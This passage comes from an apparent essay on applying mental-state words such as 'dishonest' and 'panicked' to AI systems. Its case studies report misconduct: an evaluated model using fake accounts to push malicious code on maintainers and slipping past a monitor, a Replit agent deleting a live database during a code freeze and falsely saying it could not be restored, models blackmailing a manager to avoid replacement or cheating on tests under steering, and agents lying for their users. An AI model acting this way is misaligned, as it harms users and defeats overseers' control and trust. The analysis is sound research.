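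The count also doesn't show how much the suspicion changes the model's behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this complaint about the later Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts, readings from inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, but it said little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Steering could help measure the effect. If researchers weakened the relevant state and the model began to attack outsiders, the suspicion would have been holding it back.

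### “A severe form of dishonesty”

Anthropic called the conduct in the worst run "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny. The model had emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user. After an outside developer tested some of the model's other code and warned that the code was malicious, the model used a second fake identity to vouch for the change. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model also told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair".

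To deceive someone, a speaker has to say or do something misleading, think it is misleading, and intend it to make the other person believe something false. A false statement alone is not enough for dishonesty, as DeepSeek's wrong birthdays showed.

Much of this is easier to establish here than in the birthday case. The emails were misleading, since no human user had written them. The model had created the identities shortly before, so its own text contained the information that they were fake. Its purpose is also fairly clear from how it responded to obstacles. When the warning made approval less likely, the model added an apparently independent supporter. The messages changed, but they all served to get the code accepted, and that consistency justifies talk of an aim.

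It is less clear whom the model thought it was deceiving. If it represented the maintainer as a character in the exercise, the emails were more like a bluff against a computer opponent in a card game. A player who bluffs a computer is trying to mislead it, but we wouldn't call her dishonest. So whether the model was dishonest depends on the same doubtful belief that "it thought it was a test" attributes to it. Anyone who fully accepts that explanation should hesitate over Anthropic's phrase, unless they think the model ought to have known better.

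That last option may be the most reasonable. A person who sends strangers malicious code because he has talked himself into thinking they are actors is not a straightforward liar, but we would still blame him for how he came to think so. People call this self-deception, and it is close to what Järviniemi and colleagues mean by motivated reasoning. But self-deception in a person usually involves some awareness of the unwelcome truth. For Mythos 5, the evidence of such awareness is its answers to direct questions, which come from a different continuation of the text.

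In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to show that apes could learn language. In their view, the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes, and lacked a theory to guide their observations. By their standard, a transcript with fake accounts in it is a striking anecdote, but a charge of deception also needs a hypothesis stated in advance and a comparison with conditions in which the behaviour should disappear. AISI's replays have this form, but they test whether the model would continue the attack, not whether it intended the maintainer to form a false belief.

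A direct test of deception would vary what the maintainer already knows. Suppose the simulated maintainer writes, "I know all these accounts are the same AI, and I don't mind. I only care whether the code works." A model that used the second identity to create a false impression should then drop it, because it no longer serves a purpose, whereas a model that had only picked up a pattern of posting friendly comments from several accounts might well continue.

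Even that test would rely on outputs. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence consists largely of the models' written reasoning and answers, which are hard to verify. On the internal-state reading, "it was dishonest" is true only if the model had a state that marked its claim to be a human user as false and helped produce the deceptive emails. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out that testing a detector for such states requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that labelling them requires knowing what the model believed. The emails to the maintainer would look like an ideal example if it were clear that the model took the maintainer for a person.

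"Severe" adds a moral judgement and raises a question about responsibility. Anthropic thought the model had exceeded its permissions somewhat less than in an incident that September, because it had first tried methods within the rules. The instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route to the flag, which made an honest solution very difficult, if not impossible. AISI accepted that its design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour. None of this makes the emails less deceptive, but a sentence with the model as its only subject leaves out the people who wrote the instructions, turned off the safeguards and trained the model.

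### Reasons to keep the strong words

A writer who avoided "dishonest" and reported only that the model created accounts and sent messages would be accurate, but would give developers a poor guide to what they need to prevent. Training a model never to open a second account on a software site would deal with one incident, but the next model might forge a reference or impersonate a colleague by telephone. The rule "It must not try to make people believe things it represents as false" covers all of these, as well as methods that nobody has thought of yet.

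Unlike "produced misleading text", the strong words also commit the speaker to predictions. If the model is dishonest in pursuit of its task, it should tell the truth when the truth works equally well, change its story when someone sees through it, and deceive less when it can finish the task without deceiving anyone. AISI could test the last prediction by correcting the instructions so that the model can finish the task in the intended way.

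The milder phrase has practical risks of its own, because "it thought it was a test" sounds like an excuse. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. OpenAI has reported signs that models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the ordinary internal traffic it examined. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

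## “It panicked”: an agent explains a deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. When the user pressed it for reasons, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This explanation came from the agent itself, whereas people came up with "it thought it was a test" to explain what Mythos 5 had done.

The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. He was trying out Replit, a service where people describe an app in ordinary language and an AI agent writes and runs the code. The first reader to comment on the Tom's Hardware report of the agent's words, *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, asked how an AI can panic and whether people shouldn't just call this a bug.

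### What the agent did and how it explained itself

According to SaaStr, the deletion came after nine days and more than 100 hours of work. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, and one of his instructions read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". He had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before implementing them (SFist, 2025). The agent still ran commands that erased records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

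SaaStr's account adds that Lemkin had warned the agent about the freeze eleven times in capitals. But The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) places his remark about the eleven warnings after a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. The warnings may therefore have been about invented data, though nobody disputes that there was a freeze.

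Lemkin asked the agent whether it had "deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze". It confirmed this, listed the instructions it had violated, and gave more details as he kept asking, but some of what it wrote was false.

| What the agent wrote | What is known |
|---|---|
| It had deleted live data | True, as Replit's chief executive confirmed |
| Nobody could restore the data, because it had destroyed every version of the database | False, because the restore function worked |
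| It had destroyed "months of work" | Doubtful, because Lemkin had been building the app for nine days |
| It had panicked when its queries came back empty | Unconfirmed |

The agent's false claim that the data could not be restored nearly did the most harm, because Lemkin at first believed it. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a "rollback" that also reverses database changes. Lemkin called the claim a lie, but SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to that documentation, so ignorance is a more likely explanation. Fortune (2025) credits Lemkin with restoring the data, whereas a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

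"Months of work" is a smaller but revealing error. People write this when they have lost something important, and the agent may have used the phrase simply because it suits an apology. The records may also have taken longer to collect than the app took to build.

### Where the word “panicked” could have come from

The word "panicked" could have come from the agent's training data. People who destroy something by accident often say afterwards that they panicked, and a network trained on their writing will tend to produce the same explanation, whatever happened inside it. The agent's statement is evidence about its state during the deletion only if it would have written something else had that state been different.

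A second incident a few days later supports this suspicion. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* reports that a Google coding tool lost a user's files and wrote, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically". It also referred to its own "gross incompetence". The Replit agent had called its error "a catastrophic failure on my part". Two companies' products are more likely to share a learned style of apology than a state of mind. But the style doesn't account for everything they wrote. Google's tool also wrote that a command to create a folder had probably failed without an error message, which a programmer could check.

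The way Lemkin asked probably mattered too. Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that pressing a model to admit its faults pushes it towards the character of an incompetent assistant, because the network writes whatever fits the conversation so far. Lemkin asked the agent to score the severity of what it had done, and it gave 95 out of 100. He also had it write an apology letter, but it is hard to infer much from remorse that someone has requested. However, his question about the deletion contained the words "without permission" and "freeze" but, as reported, did not mention panic, so it explains why the agent confessed better than it explains why the agent gave panic as its reason.

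An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers could take the transcript up to the deletion and ask the agent for an explanation, neutrally in some runs and accusingly in others. They could also have an ordinary scheduled script issue the deletion command, then edit the transcript to attribute the command to the agent. If the agent still wrote that it had panicked, its use of the word could not come from a state in which it chose the command, because a script issued that command.

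### How well models report their own states

A language model could in principle report on an earlier state. As long as the text of the session remains in its input, the network has access to the activations for that text when it writes its explanation. Experiments can test whether models use them.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put a known state into a model and then asked it about that state. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern while it answered. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identify the thought correctly. The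 report had to come first because a model that had already written about dust could have inferred the injection from its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they were not simply making it agreeable.

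A model that misses four out of five injected thoughts can still be worth believing when it reports one. With no false reports in 100 trials, the underlying false-report rate is probably below 3%. If it is, and researchers inject a thought in half of all trials, at least 0.20/(0.20 + 0.03), or about 87%, of the model's reports would be correct. Its denials would be much weaker evidence. In one trial, researchers injected the pattern for "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

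These figures come from a prompt that explained the experiment. The Replit agent had no such preparation, so a different test is closer to its situation. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. By the same calculation, only about 68% of its yeses would follow an injection, and the answer hinted at the right concept in just two of 50 trials. Even in successful trials, Lindsey suspects the model invented much of the detail, such as the feeling that a thought stood out unnaturally.

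Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to Lemkin's questioning because it concerns something the model appeared to have done. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the word, the model accepted the word as its own choice. So models can draw on earlier states when they explain an output, and "I panicked" could have had such a basis. The experiment also shows that a model can be made to give a sincere-looking confession to something it never chose.

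Asking a model for a number instead of a word also has difficulties. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, asked a small Llama model to rate its happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9 during 40 conversations. They compared the ratings with readings from probes built from the model's activations while it was instructed to act, for example, happy or sad. When the software always chose the most likely digit, the ratings hardly varied and were almost useless.

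The probabilities behind the digits were much more informative. If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 8 a probability of 0.1, its average rating is 7.1. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 7.4, but the printed answer is 7 in both cases. The rank correlation between these averages and the probe readings ranged from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest (1 would be perfect agreement). Steering the model along a probe's direction also moved its ratings, so the link is causal.

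A sceptic could reply that the probe and the rating both respond to the tone of the conversation. That fairly describes what the study measures, and it doesn't require the model to have moods of its own. But it also means that a model's answer can carry information about its activations that the printed text doesn't show. Anyone wondering whether the Replit agent's "panicked" was more than a phrase would learn more from the probability of that word, under several versions of the question, than from the one reply Lemkin saw.

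### Evidence that something like panic changes behaviour

On the internal-state reading, "it panicked" means that a state with the right content was active before the deletion and helped cause it. This could be true even if the agent had no reliable access to that state when it wrote its explanation. Evidence for such states comes from other models.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on its models of that name, describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the video game *Pokémon Blue* with software by an independent developer, Joel Zhang. When its Pokémon were low on health, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it had to heal them or escape at once. Its play then became worse, and it sometimes stopped using a route-finding tool that it had previously used well. This happened often enough for people watching the live stream to notice.

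That is good support for the behavioural reading, since "it's panicking" predicted that the model would neglect its tools. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because low health tends to occur in difficult parts of the game, where the model might play badly anyway, and the report gives no counts. The repeated text could also have crowded out everything else in the input, as the report says false statements in the model's notes did. One could compare moments of equally low health with and without the alarmed reasoning, or delete that reasoning and see whether the model goes back to the route tool.

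Anthropic has looked for the causes directly. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then averaged the activations for each emotion to get its pattern. The patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For instance, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the readings shifted as the number of milligrams went from safe to dangerous. The pattern for "afraid" makes the word "panic" more likely.

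The researchers then steered the model in a test where an AI assistant learns that a manager is about to replace it and is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of the model blackmailed the manager in 22% of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" pattern raised the rate to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to 0%. Subtracting "calm" raised the rate to 66% and produced reasoning that most readers would call panicked, some of it in capitals.

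Programming tasks are closer to Lemkin's case. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model tests that it could pass only by cheating and measured how often it did so, for example by writing code that worked only on the test data. Across the range of steering they tried, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as they increased "desperate", and fell from about 65% to about 10% as they increased "calm". In one run without steering, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger as the model's attempts failed and weakened once a cheat had passed. An agent that gets empty results from a database it is supposed to look after is in a comparable position, so it is plausible that a similar pattern was active in the Replit agent.

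The explanation that the agent panicked is no more than plausible. The patterns mark whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity that amounts to a mood of the Assistant's. The panic feature in the geometry problem was also active in many transcripts that showed no sign of distress. Unpleasant emotions don't always make behaviour worse, either. Steering towards "sad" reduced blackmail, and steering away from "nervous" increased it, apparently because the model lost its scruples. A more nervous Replit agent might have asked Lemkin before deleting the database.

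The agent may instead have calmly made a mistake about what the database contained. An agent that gets no records back may conclude that the database is empty, and rebuilding an empty database is a routine step that loses nothing. Later events fit this explanation at least as well as panic. According to The Register, Lemkin tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke it within seconds, at the start of the day's work and with no apparent emergency, so it evidently didn't need to panic to ignore a freeze. To test the two explanations, researchers could replay the session from the point where the queries came back empty, with and without extra "calm". "It panicked" would be a good explanation if the added "calm" stopped the deletions, and a bad one if they continued at the same rate.

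### Whether the agent felt anything

A person who panics feels their heart race and senses that something terrible is about to happen. None of the evidence above bears on whether the agent had an experience like that. Sofroniew and colleagues found what they call "functional emotions", patterns that influence behaviour as an emotion would, and state that these don't imply subjective experience. Lindsey also leaves the question open. Goedecke is more certain, writing that there is no sentient creature there to judge and that the model can't feel bad. He may be right, but his advice to correct models calmly holds either way if hostile messages make a model's next answers worse.

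### The agent, its access and the company

"The agent panicked" also bears on blame. It attributes the deletion to a brief lapse by the agent, and it works as an excuse because people blame someone who panicked less than someone who acted deliberately. Someone could also explain the same deletion by saying "The agent had permission to delete live data" or "The company shipped it without a safeguard." All three sentences could be true at once, but each directs attention to a different party and a different repair.

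The second sentence is the best established. At the time, an app on Replit used a single database for both testing and live customer data, and the agent could write to it. One wrong command was therefore enough to destroy customer data, whatever state the agent was in. If the databases had been separate, the agent would have destroyed only test records. Lemkin accepts some of the fault, because he had never thought that the test and live versions would share a database.

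Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted most of it. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". Within days, Replit announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, access to its documentation for the agent, and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation began as a beta release. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. None of these repairs was meant to make the agent less prone to panic. Lemkin welcomed them but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

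Users can also say that they made the mistake themselves. A developer named Grigorev told Fortune (2026) that AI assistants save a lot of time but that people should learn from "mistakes I made" and build safeguards into their work. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code let users decide which actions need their approval, and some users choose to approve fewer because it is faster. "The company shipped it without a safeguard" would be unfair where a user has made that choice, but it was fair to Replit because Lemkin had no setting that would have enforced his freeze.

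Studies of whether the wording shifts blame or trust have had mixed results. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues described an art-making system to some people as a tool and to others as an agent. The wording changed how human-like the system seemed and how people divided credit and responsibility for the picture. In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues randomly assigned 954 people to read about fictitious AI products in either human-like or plain language. Overall, people did not trust the products more when the language was human-like. The kind of product seemed to matter more than the language.

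Credit for a picture and trust in a product differ from blame for a deleted database. A direct test would give everyone the same facts about Lemkin's case, vary only which of the three sentences comes first, and ask people to divide 100 points of blame between the agent, Lemkin and Replit. It should include a version that reads "the agent panicked because it had access to live data and nobody had built a safeguard". If that version shifted as much blame to Replit as the sentence about safeguards did on its own, the problem with "it panicked" would be that speakers usually leave out the explanation, and they could keep the word if they added one.

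## Can descriptions of output constraints replace mental-state words?

Some speakers would rather replace words like "panicked" than keep them and add an explanation. They have at least three other kinds of description of language models in mind, and the triangle problem provides an example of each.

An output constraint for that problem would be "On this question, the model tends to finish with 48." It covers only which outputs the system gives in which contexts. A fact about training or the prompt, such as that training over-rewarded 48, concerns the output's history. A non-mental description of the mechanism concerns what happens inside the network, for instance that a pattern promoting "48" was active before the model had written any algebra.

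Only a description of the output constraint avoids claims about the system's internals or history. Anyone who can collect enough outputs can check it, including people outside the company that trained the model. But it explains very little. Saying "It finished with 48 because it tends to finish with 48" is like saying that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, as the doctor does in Molière's play. Facts about training and mechanism can explain more, but most users can't get the evidence for them.

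Descriptions of mechanism can also assume something about a model's internal state. "No suitable token was available" describes the seahorse replies without mental words, but a fish emoji is unsuitable only because something in the network stood for a seahorse. A speaker who gives this explanation therefore still makes the kind of claim that the internal-state reading requires.

### Proposals for changing the vocabulary

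Shanahan would let people keep most mental-state words, provided they keep reminding themselves how the system works. If someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model continues with "Neil Armstrong", Shanahan thinks the user has really asked which words are likely to follow that sequence, given the statistics of public text. The model generates "the Shire" after "Frodo Baggins returned to" in the same way. A user who forgets this may trust both continuations equally, although the first is about the world and the second is about a novel.

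He has no objection to "my phone thinks we're in the car park", because nobody takes it seriously enough to ask the phone to try harder. People are more tempted to take such shorthand literally with language models, because telling a model to "think step by step" can improve its answers. He is also willing to say that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does.

The reminder that a model produces likely continuations is good protection against trusting it too much, but it applies equally to every output. The airline's chatbot produced a likely continuation when it gave gate 12, and the same would have been true of gate 30, so the reminder doesn't help an engineer find the fault.

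In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) want people to call a model's written working "intermediate tokens" instead of "thoughts" or "reasoning", because they doubt that the meaning of the text explains why it helps.

Their best evidence comes from small networks they trained to find paths through mazes. The training text included the working of A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, so the researchers could check the networks' own working mechanically. Whether the working was valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. They then trained networks on mazes paired with the working for a different maze. Accuracy was high when all of the working was correct or all of it was swapped, and fell only when the training text mixed the two. This suggests that accuracy depended more on a consistent pattern in the training text than on sensible steps.

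The length of the working could also mislead. A network trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long working for an open grid with no maze, sometimes until it ran out of room. In a separate study, showing people a model's working, or a summary of it, made them trust the answer more, whether the answer was right or wrong.

In place of "thoughts", Kambhampati and colleagues suggest thinking of the working as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, a useful addition PA is any text for which

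P(the model solves T, given T + PA) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

This definition does not require PA to make sense to a reader. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) concludes that it is unwise to rely on these tokens to monitor safety until there is better evidence that they correspond to what the network computes.

The maze results show that invalid steps can help a model, but not that the steps large models write usually help in this way. When Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with a misleading version, the answers often changed, so the content mattered in those models. "Intermediate tokens" is a sensible name until someone has checked whether the meaning of the steps affects the answer. If altering a step changes the answer in the way the step's meaning would suggest, calling the steps "reasoning" lets us predict something that calling them "intermediate tokens" doesn't.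 Kambhampati and colleagues also exempt commands to outside tools from their argument, because those commands have to mean something outside the model.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, are more concerned about how human-like words affect researchers. To measure how common such framing is, they hid the phrase that refers to the system in a sentence and had a language model estimate which pronoun would fit. They counted an abstract as human-like if "he" or "she" was more probable than "it" in at least one sentence. Among computer science papers that mention a system, network or model, the share with human-like abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers about large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

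Ibrahim and Cheng argue that thinking of models in human terms leaves good ideas unexplored. Most models read tokens that roughly follow human words, although reading raw bytes has shown promise and copes better with spelling errors. Most models also reason in written language, but some researchers have fed a network's final internal state straight back into it without first turning it into a word. Ibrahim and Cheng want to keep the human-like approach, which they credit with inspiring step-by-step prompting, and explore others alongside it.

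Their figures show that the framing is common and growing, but not that it caused the neglect. Researchers may have concentrated on written reasoning because it worked. The measure also scores only how human a sentence sounds, so it doesn't distinguish careless mental-state descriptions from well-supported ones.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that the problem extends to ordinary verbs. "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" gives the program the grammatical role of a speaker. They recommend describing specific capacities, and call systems that pursue goals set by people "agentic tools". The term is useful because it indicates that people are involved, but anyone predicting what the tool will do next still has to find out which goal it is pursuing.

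A 2026 forum post, *Not a Goal. A Goal-like behavior*, proposes adding "-like" to every mental-state word, so that a model exhibits "goal-like" or "deception-like" behaviour. The post argues that this would have prevented misunderstandings such as the 2022 claim that Google's LaMDA was sentient. It also argues that safety work should target the effects of goal-like behaviour, which are nearly the same whether or not the goal is real. A footnote concedes that there is no proof yet that the new wording helps.

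The post's first commenter asked when a writer may drop the suffix "-like". The commenter noted that people write that a bird laid an egg, not that it exhibited egg-laying behaviour, and asked whether, if a chatbot exhibited only deception-like behaviour, its user exhibited only being-deceived-like behaviour. The author answered that "-like" should go once someone has proved that the system has the capacity in question. Another reader replied that leading models already pass that test, and the author said the bar was intentionally high.

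The bird example is a good objection to adding "-like" everywhere, though it is easier to verify that something is an egg than that a system has a goal. A writer who uses "goal-like" does make clear that they are claiming only the behavioural reading, much as Chalmers does with "quasi-". But the term doesn't describe an output constraint. To predict what a system with a goal-like pattern will do next, we still have to work out what someone with that goal would do.

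### An agent that takes the tests to be in the wrong folder

A hypothetical case shows how much an output constraint would have to cover. A developer moved a software project's tests from folder A to folder B, leaving a few old files behind, and a coding agent wrongly takes the tests to be in folder A.

Suppose the agent's goal is to add a test for a new function. From this goal and the false belief, we can predict that it will look in folder A to see how the existing tests are written, save the new test there, run the tests in that folder, and report that everything passed. If a user asks where the tests are, it will answer "folder A".

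To get the same predictions without mentioning a belief or a goal, we need a rule for each situation. The middle column of the table lists these rules, and the right-hand column lists the rules for another task, in which the agent has to rename a variable everywhere except in the tests.

| What the text so far ends with | Output when the task is to add a test | Output when the task is to rename a variable everywhere except in the tests |
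|---|---|---|
| The request | A command to list the files in folder A | A command to search every folder except A |
| The results of that command | A command to save a new file in folder A | Commands to edit the matching files, including those in folder B |
| Confirmation of the change | A command to run the tests in folder A | A second search, again leaving out folder A |
| "Where are the tests?" | "Folder A" | "Folder A" |

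The belief is the same in both columns, but all the rules except the last have changed. In the first task the agent works in folder A, and in the second it avoids folder A and alters the real tests in folder B, which the user wanted to prevent. Someone who had only the rules for the first task would have had no reason to expect that, but knowing about the false belief would have let them warn the user before the agent started.

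Describing an agent by its beliefs and goals saves more writing as their number grows. Ten beliefs about a project and ten goals take 20 descriptions, plus the assumption that the agent acts sensibly on them. Describing the same behavior with rules alone could take 100 lists, one for each pairing of a belief and a goal. If the user corrects the agent by writing "The tests are in folder B", we replace one belief, whereas we would have to edit every list that mentions folder A.

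A defender of output constraints could look for a shorter rule: "Whenever a task involves finding or avoiding the tests, the agent's commands treat folder A as their location." This rule covers both columns and mentions no inner state, but it restates the behavioural reading of "it believes the tests are in folder A". Anyone using the rule must also know what each task requires, which is what the goal supplied. Both sides then make the same predictions, so their disagreement is about whether to use the word "believes".

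### Chisholm, Geach and the early queen

In 1957, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each raised a similar difficulty for behaviourism, the attempt to translate talk about minds into talk about behaviour. Suppose we translate "Ann believes that it is raining" as "Ann will take an umbrella". The translation fails if Ann enjoys getting wet. We can add "if she wants to stay dry", but "wants" is another mental word. If we translate "she wants to stay dry" as "she will take an umbrella when it rains", we have to add that she believes it is raining. Geach argued that no particular behaviour follows from a belief without a suitable wish, and Chisholm argued that every attempted translation seems to bring back some mental word.

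Chisholm and Geach's objection was serious when applied to people because nobody had a complete non-mental description of what people do. Such a description exists for a language model, because its developers have the whole network. An output constraint that covers every case is therefore possible in principle, despite the objection.

Nobody could use a complete description of an agent's output constraints. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token texts, and an agent's text may run to many thousands of tokens. The network can compute its probabilities for any one text, but a reader can't tell from those probabilities that folder B is in danger. McCarthy made the same complaint about complete program listings. So descriptions of output constraints can replace mental-state words if they can be unmanageably long, but a description short enough to be useful usually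 has to mention what the agent is trying to do and what it takes to be true.

There are exceptions, apparently including one of Dennett's best-known examples. A chess programmer told him that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Dennett observed that nothing in the program corresponded to such a rule, but the remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board. Describing the output constraint, as in "It moves its queen early in the game", seems equally useful here.

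Yet the two descriptions differ slightly. Pawns block the queen at the start of a game, so someone who accepts the programmer's remark will expect the program to favour early pawn moves that open a path for the queen. The constraint about the queen doesn't imply any such preference. If the program favoured those pawn moves, that would be a reason to keep the programmer's description. Otherwise, the plain constraint would be better.

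The chess example also gives a reason for caution about the internal-state reading. If researchers look inside the coding agent and find no feature for "the tests are in folder A", they haven't refuted the behavioural reading, because the pattern in the agent's behaviour may come from many parts of the network working together, as the chess program's pattern came from many parts of its code.

### Whether the words predict anything new

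The wrong-folder example assumes that the agent behaves as the belief would lead us to expect, but real agents may not. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) defend their use of words like "deceive" by appealing to prediction. They simulated a company in which four employees have their personal AI agents divide up some work. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, have each told colleagues in confidence that they refuse to work with Bob, who has harassed them. One of them has to join Bob on a search project, while the other can join Dan on a review. Dan's agent keeps asking for reasons, but all the agents have instructions not to reveal what their employee shared privately.

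Of 140 agents that ran on openly available models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons. A typical reason was that Alice was well suited to the review, although she had written to a colleague that she was badly prepared for it.

Taraz and colleagues argue that an observer who works out an agent's goal from the first half of a run can forecast the second half far better than one who doesn't. They report that this usually held in their experiments but don't give figures. One could easily measure the difference by giving forecasters the first half of each run, with and without a statement of the goal, and scoring their predictions.

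The comparison should also include a good output constraint. "It argues for the review whenever anyone asks" would predict much of the second half without mentioning a goal. Researchers could test the two descriptions against each other by moving Bob to the review. An agent that aims to avoid Bob should then argue for the search project, while one that fits the constraint should keep arguing for the review.

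In one of their existing experiments, they gave Alice's agent a meeting request from another colleague that it could use as an excuse to miss the first meeting with Bob. In a control without the private grievance, agents did not cite the request as an excuse. Whether agents used the excuse therefore depended on whether they had a reason to avoid Bob, which suggests that avoiding him was their goal.

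Marks and colleagues use mental-state descriptions to make a harder prediction, about how training on one task will affect behaviour on others. They ask what sort of character would give a certain reply to a certain request, and expect training on that reply to make the Assistant more like that character. Other researchers had found that a model trained to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people, but that this didn't happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. This fits their approach, because a person who slips security holes into someone's program is probably malicious or careless, whereas a person who writes them on request is just following instructions.

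This result is very hard to explain with an output constraint. "It writes insecure code when asked for code" doesn't predict how the model will respond in conversations about harming people. A fact about training explains more, because the requests were part of the training data and differed between the two versions. But that fact alone gives no reason to expect such a small difference to matter so much, while a description of a character does.

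Most of these results were known before Marks and colleagues explained them, which weakens the evidence. They also make at least one prediction, though they don't report testing it. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to keep its instructions secret. It could train the chatbot to say either that it doesn't know the instructions or that it can't disclose them. Both replies protect the secret, but the first is a lie, so Marks and colleagues predict that training on it will make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere.

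A critic can object that any behaviour can be explained afterwards by some belief or wish. If the model trained on insecure code had stayed friendly, someone could have explained that it took the code for a classroom exercise. If the coding agent unexpectedly deletes folder A, someone can add that it wanted to save space. If an observer can add a new belief or wish after each surprise, no behaviour can count against the explanation, so it predicts nothing.

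This objection is sound against explanations made up afterwards, but not against mental-state descriptions in general. "It thought it was a test" implied a prediction that the replays of the AI Security Institute's incident could contradict, and the simplest version of the explanation failed. The remedy is to specify the beliefs and goals before looking at the next output, and to count every later addition against the explanation.

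### A formal test: agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this kind of accounting into a calculation by comparing how probable a system's observed behaviour is under two descriptions. The first treats the system as a "device" that follows a table giving an action for each context. The second treats it as an "agent" that has a goal and mostly takes the best available action towards it.

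They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. The device's context was the kind of cell in front of it, of which there were six, and the direction of its last move, of which there were four. A table therefore had 24 entries, and there were 4²⁴ different tables. The agent had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. Both descriptions allowed for occasional errors, and before seeing any moves the researchers gave each an equal chance of being right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is then

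P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

Each score in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a description assigned to the moves, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
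| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then another, and the agent could change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Made the same moves, but the agent had to keep one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the scores differ by about 6.85, so the odds favour the agent description by about 940 to 1. The circles are much easier to predict with the device description. The third row shows that a system can be quite inefficient and still be better described as having a goal, because the route to the blue balloon was hard to explain any other way.

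The fourth and fifth rows answer the worry about stories made up afterwards. An agent description limited to one goal did worse than the device description, but one that could include a change of goal did better, even though the calculation treated a change at any given step as unlikely. Someone who invented a new goal for every step would be penalized each time, and their description would soon do worse than a simple table.

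In another run, the triangle followed the walls. The device description was clearly better than saying that the triangle wanted to avoid them, because a short rule about turning at a wall covered what it did. Orseau and colleagues also discuss some of Dennett's examples informally. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. For the network in AlphaGo that proposes Go moves, a mechanical description would mostly be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and informative. Language models are similar, although it is usually harder to say what their goal is.

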